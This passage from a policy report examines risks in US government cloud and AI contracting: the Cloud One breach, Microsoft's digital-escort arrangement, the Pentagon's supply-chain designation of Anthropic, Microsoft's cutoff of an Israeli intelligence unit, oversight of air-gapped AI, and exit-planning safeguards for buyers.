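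The breach also shows a limit of the concentration index. Cloud One has four cloud suppliers, but if one control plane manages all their services, a single flaw there could affect all four. Taylar Rajic of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, goes further, arguing that risks "cascade" when the Air Force depends on several vendors. Extra suppliers do give attackers more software to search for flaws, but they still help if one company fails, provided the customer can run each cloud separately.

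In response, the Air Force paused the transfer of back-office applications to Cloud One and blocked updates to those already there. As a result, teams couldn't install fixes just as companies across the industry were disclosing serious new flaws. The Associated Press's source says the Pentagon has dealt with the threat, but the Air Force won't discuss it.

### Engineers in China and their "digital escorts"

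In July 2025 ProPublica revealed that Microsoft had used engineers in China for nearly a decade to help maintain Defense Department systems holding IL4 and IL5 data. To get round the department's limits on foreign staff, Microsoft had a cleared American, called a digital escort, enter the commands:

1. An engineer in China took on a maintenance job.
2. An escort in the United States met the engineer on a video call.
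3. The engineer sent the commands for the job.
4. The escort copied them into the government cloud.

The escorts often knew much less about the systems than the engineers they supervised. One contractor, Insight Global, advertised an escort job starting at $18 an hour. The main requirement was a Secret clearance, and technical skills were only "highly preferred". Insight Global's team of about 50 handled hundreds of exchanges a month with Microsoft's engineers in China. Matthew Erickson, a former Microsoft engineer who worked on the system, said escorts "would have no idea" if a script with an innocent name did something malicious.

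Microsoft said its foreign workers had no direct access to customer data, and that it trained the escorts and reviewed requests internally. Erickson said the engineers could disrupt only a limited part of the system. There is no public evidence that any of them attacked it, although such an attack might be hard to detect.

Microsoft also says it disclosed the arrangement. In August 2025 ProPublica obtained the 125-page security plan that Microsoft had submitted that February. DISA accepted the plan, which said that screened operators would escort "non-screened personnel" but didn't mention China or foreign engineers.

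The outside assessor, Kratos, didn't prevent this either. Microsoft chose and paid Kratos, as the government's process allows. A former Microsoft employee called this "paying for the outcome you want", which Kratos strongly denies. Another case suggests the problem extends beyond escorts. *Federal Cyber Experts Thought Microsoft's Cloud Was "a Pile of Shit"* (Dudley and Burke, 2026) reports that FedRAMP authorised a major Microsoft cloud product even though the company couldn't fully explain how it protected sensitive data. Officials may therefore authorise a product without fully understanding the risk they are accepting.

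The rules changed quickly after the first report:

| Date | Change | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Microsoft stopped using engineers in China for Defense Department clouds | Engineers in other foreign countries |
| September 2025 | The department limited the work to people from "non-adversarial countries", and required technically qualified escorts and detailed logs | Escorted foreign engineers from permitted countries |
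| December 2025 | A new law barred people from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea from the department's clouds | People from other countries, and other agencies' clouds |

The September rule, which ProPublica also reported, addresses the skills gap most directly. It requires the logs to record the escort, the engineer's country of origin and each command. GovWin's *Cloud Computing Provisions in the FY 2026 NDAA* (2025) notes that the December law applies even when an American supervises the work, so companies can't avoid it by using escorts.

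These changes should close the route from China into the Pentagon's clouds, if companies comply. They don't cover Microsoft's Government Community Cloud, which other agencies use and where the company confirmed to ProPublica that it had used similar escorts. It is unknown whether the old arrangement did any damage. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered an investigation and an outside audit in August 2025, but in December the Pentagon didn't answer ProPublica's questions about their progress.

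### The Pentagon's break with Anthropic

Anthropic wanted its Pentagon contract to rule out certain uses linked to mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, but the Pentagon insisted that the contract allow "all lawful purposes". When talks broke down in early 2026, the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. According to DefenseScoop, the Pentagon normally reserves that label for foreign adversaries.

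The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, and courts have ruled differently on the two designations. In August 2026, a federal court in California found that one was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On 25 September, a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November.

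An air gap removes only part of that ability. Anthropic can't change the weights of a model in a sealed region, but it decides how the model will behave when delivered and what the next version will be like. The same is true of OpenAI, Google and xAI. The government could reply that a company which has openly objected to certain uses is more likely to build its objections into the model.

The Pentagon began moving its classified work to other models without waiting for the appeals court. Its technology chief, Emil Michael, reported in September that most of the work had moved and that he expected the rest to follow by the end of the month. Vincent reports that the Palantir work, including its Maven software, had moved months earlier. It is unknown whether the Pentagon met the September deadline or how much the move cost.

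Replacing most of the models took about six months, and was easier because OpenAI's models were already authorised for Secret work. Changing clouds would probably take longer, because each system would need a new approval. If an office had 120 systems on Amazon's cloud and could approve ten a month, the approvals alone would take a year.

The timing would also depend on whether another cloud was ready. If the intelligence agencies had fallen out with Amazon before Microsoft's Top Secret regions opened in 2021, they would have had no other commercial cloud for Top Secret data.

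Michael said that being "solely reliant on one model" was a mistake regardless of the dispute, because that model might have fallen behind its competitors. The May agreements with eight companies were partly meant to prevent such reliance.

### Microsoft's withdrawal from an Israeli unit

In August 2025 the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was keeping a vast archive of Palestinians' phone calls in Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft hired a law firm to investigate. The company said it didn't look at the customer's files, but its business records supported parts of the reporting, including the use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services.

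On 25 September Microsoft announced that it had disabled some storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry, because its terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians. The wider military kept other Microsoft services. The Guardian reported that the unit's archive held as much as 8,000 terabytes, that the unit had apparently moved it out of the Netherlands within days of the first article, and that it planned to use Amazon's cloud instead. There is little sign that Microsoft's withdrawal ended the surveillance.

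To act, Microsoft needed records of what the customer was using and the ability to disable it remotely. An air gap makes both harder. In a region that the supplier runs, such as Amazon's Top Secret cloud, the supplier's cleared employees may be able to see how much storage and how many chips a customer uses. But they couldn't necessarily tell the company's lawyers or executives, and telling a journalist could be a crime. To stop the service, the company would have to instruct staff who work inside a secure building under the government's rules.

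If the customer runs the cloud itself, the supplier may be unable to see how it is used. In May 2025, after a review found no breach of its terms, Microsoft acknowledged that it doesn't know what customers do with its software on their own servers. In an arrangement like Google's with the German armed forces, the supplier could withhold updates but couldn't switch the cloud off.

Buyers and critics can therefore disagree about whether a supplier should be able to turn off a government's cloud. An ally worried about American pressure doesn't want any supplier to have that power, but someone worried about how the ally's intelligence service uses the cloud may want the supplier to keep it.

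### Does sealed AI capacity give the executive too much power?

The argument about state power is that AI reduces the number of people a government needs. A large surveillance programme once required thousands of analysts to listen and read, and any of them might refuse, complain to an overseer or talk to the press. AI can do much of that work. If the AI runs in an air-gapped facility, the supplier sees less of the work, and classification hides it from most other people. A president or defence secretary could then act with fewer people in a position to object.

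Such a programme wouldn't need much hardware. The Guardian reported that Unit 8200's internal slogan was "a million calls an hour", which gives a scale for a rough estimate:

1. If each call lasts three minutes and produces about 600 tokens, the word fragments that language models process, a million calls an hour come to about 170,000 tokens a second.
2. A model with 70 billion weights needs roughly 140 billion calculations to read one token. At half its peak speed, an H100 can read about 3,500 a second.
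3. Reading every transcript would therefore take about 50 chips.

Transcribing speech and writing summaries would take more, perhaps several times as many, but the small ten-rack region described earlier, with about 1,800 H100e, would probably be enough. A government's share of the world's AI chips is therefore a poor measure of this danger.

Congress, inspectors general and the courts are supposed to prevent such abuses. Congress has the best record in these cases. It passed a law within five months of the first report on digital escorts, and required the Pentagon to brief its defence committees by June 2026 and then every year for three years. But the arrangement had lasted through three administrations before that report. Congress also wants faster approvals. A section of the same law sets mandatory timelines for officials deciding whether to authorise systems in the cloud, according to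 the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*.

Inspectors general, the watchdogs inside each department, can see classified records that journalists can't, but none of them exposed any of these four cases. The defence secretary can block an investigation by the Pentagon's inspector general on national security grounds, as long as Congress receives an explanation. President Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general and more than a dozen others in January 2025.

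The Anthropic case shows that courts will examine a national security decision, and one ruled against the government. But Anthropic knew about the designation and could afford to sue, while people under secret surveillance often can't show that it has affected them. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to a surveillance law because the lawyers, journalists and human rights groups who brought it couldn't prove that the government was likely to intercept their communications.

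All these checks work better once somebody outside has noticed a problem, and an air gap makes that harder. ProPublica used a job advertisement and LinkedIn profiles to trace the escort system, and Reuters found five people willing to talk about Cloud One. Neither case is known to have involved a classified system, where sources would face much greater legal risks.

Some of the secrecy doesn't come from classification. *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's main AI office, recently renamed the Super Intelligence Office, now lists only two officials on its website. Spokespeople wouldn't confirm who runs Maven. The department used to disclose more, so it could do so again without connecting anything to the internet.

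The opposing view is that private companies have too much power over the state. Unlike a software company, an elected government answers to voters for how it uses its military. If the Pentagon rents its computing and AI models, a few executives could decide which lawful operations it may carry out, perhaps during a war. Michael complained that Anthropic "didn't really want to work with us in the way we wanted".

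The cases only partly support this view. Anthropic tried to set conditions and lost its place in the Pentagon's classified work. Microsoft imposed conditions on Unit 8200, but the unit reportedly had another supplier in mind. A company has real leverage only when the customer can't replace it soon. Amazon might have had that leverage with the intelligence agencies when it was their only Top Secret cloud provider.

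More competition would reduce that leverage, but it would also make a supplier's refusal a weaker check on the government. A government that can replace any supplier within six months can replace one that objects to mass surveillance. Suppliers' terms are therefore a poor substitute for legal limits, and those limits need overseers with the clearances and technical staff to inspect the sealed systems directly.

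### Safeguards a buyer can check

Most government buyers have a written exit plan, but only a test shows how long leaving a supplier would take. The minimum is the time needed to transfer the data. An archive of 8,000 terabytes, the reported size of Unit 8200's, would take about 74 days to transfer at 10 gigabits per second and just over seven days at 100 gigabits per second. A cross-domain gateway that inspects each file could be much slower. Buyers should move one real system each year, run it in the new location for a week, and record the time and cost, including the time for a new security approval.

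That test will also show whether the software relies on features that only one cloud has. The buyer should keep its encryption keys, user permissions and test results outside the supplier's control, because it can't get the application running again with only a copy of the data.

A second supplier helps only if it is authorised at the same level as the first and has enough spare computers. If an agency uses 3,000 chips from one supplier and 1,000 from another, losing the first leaves it with a quarter of its capacity. The agency should decide in advance which work would get those 1,000 chips, or pay to reserve more. The two clouds also need separate administrator accounts and control planes, so that one break-in doesn't give hackers access to both.

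None of this helps if nobody notices the attack, as Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told DefenseScoop. Buyers should require suppliers and contractors to report incidents by a fixed deadline, and should publish what they can. For Cloud One, the Air Force could give the dates of the break-in and its discovery, the highest Impact Level affected, and whose software contained the flaw, without explaining how to exploit it.

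The Cyber Safety Review Board, a government panel, published such a report on a 2023 attack in which Chinese hackers took about 60,000 emails from the State Department. The board blamed Microsoft's security lapses, but its report didn't mention digital escorts, so even a published investigation can miss a serious weakness. The Trump administration dismissed the board's members in January 2025, before the board could examine the escort system or Cloud One.
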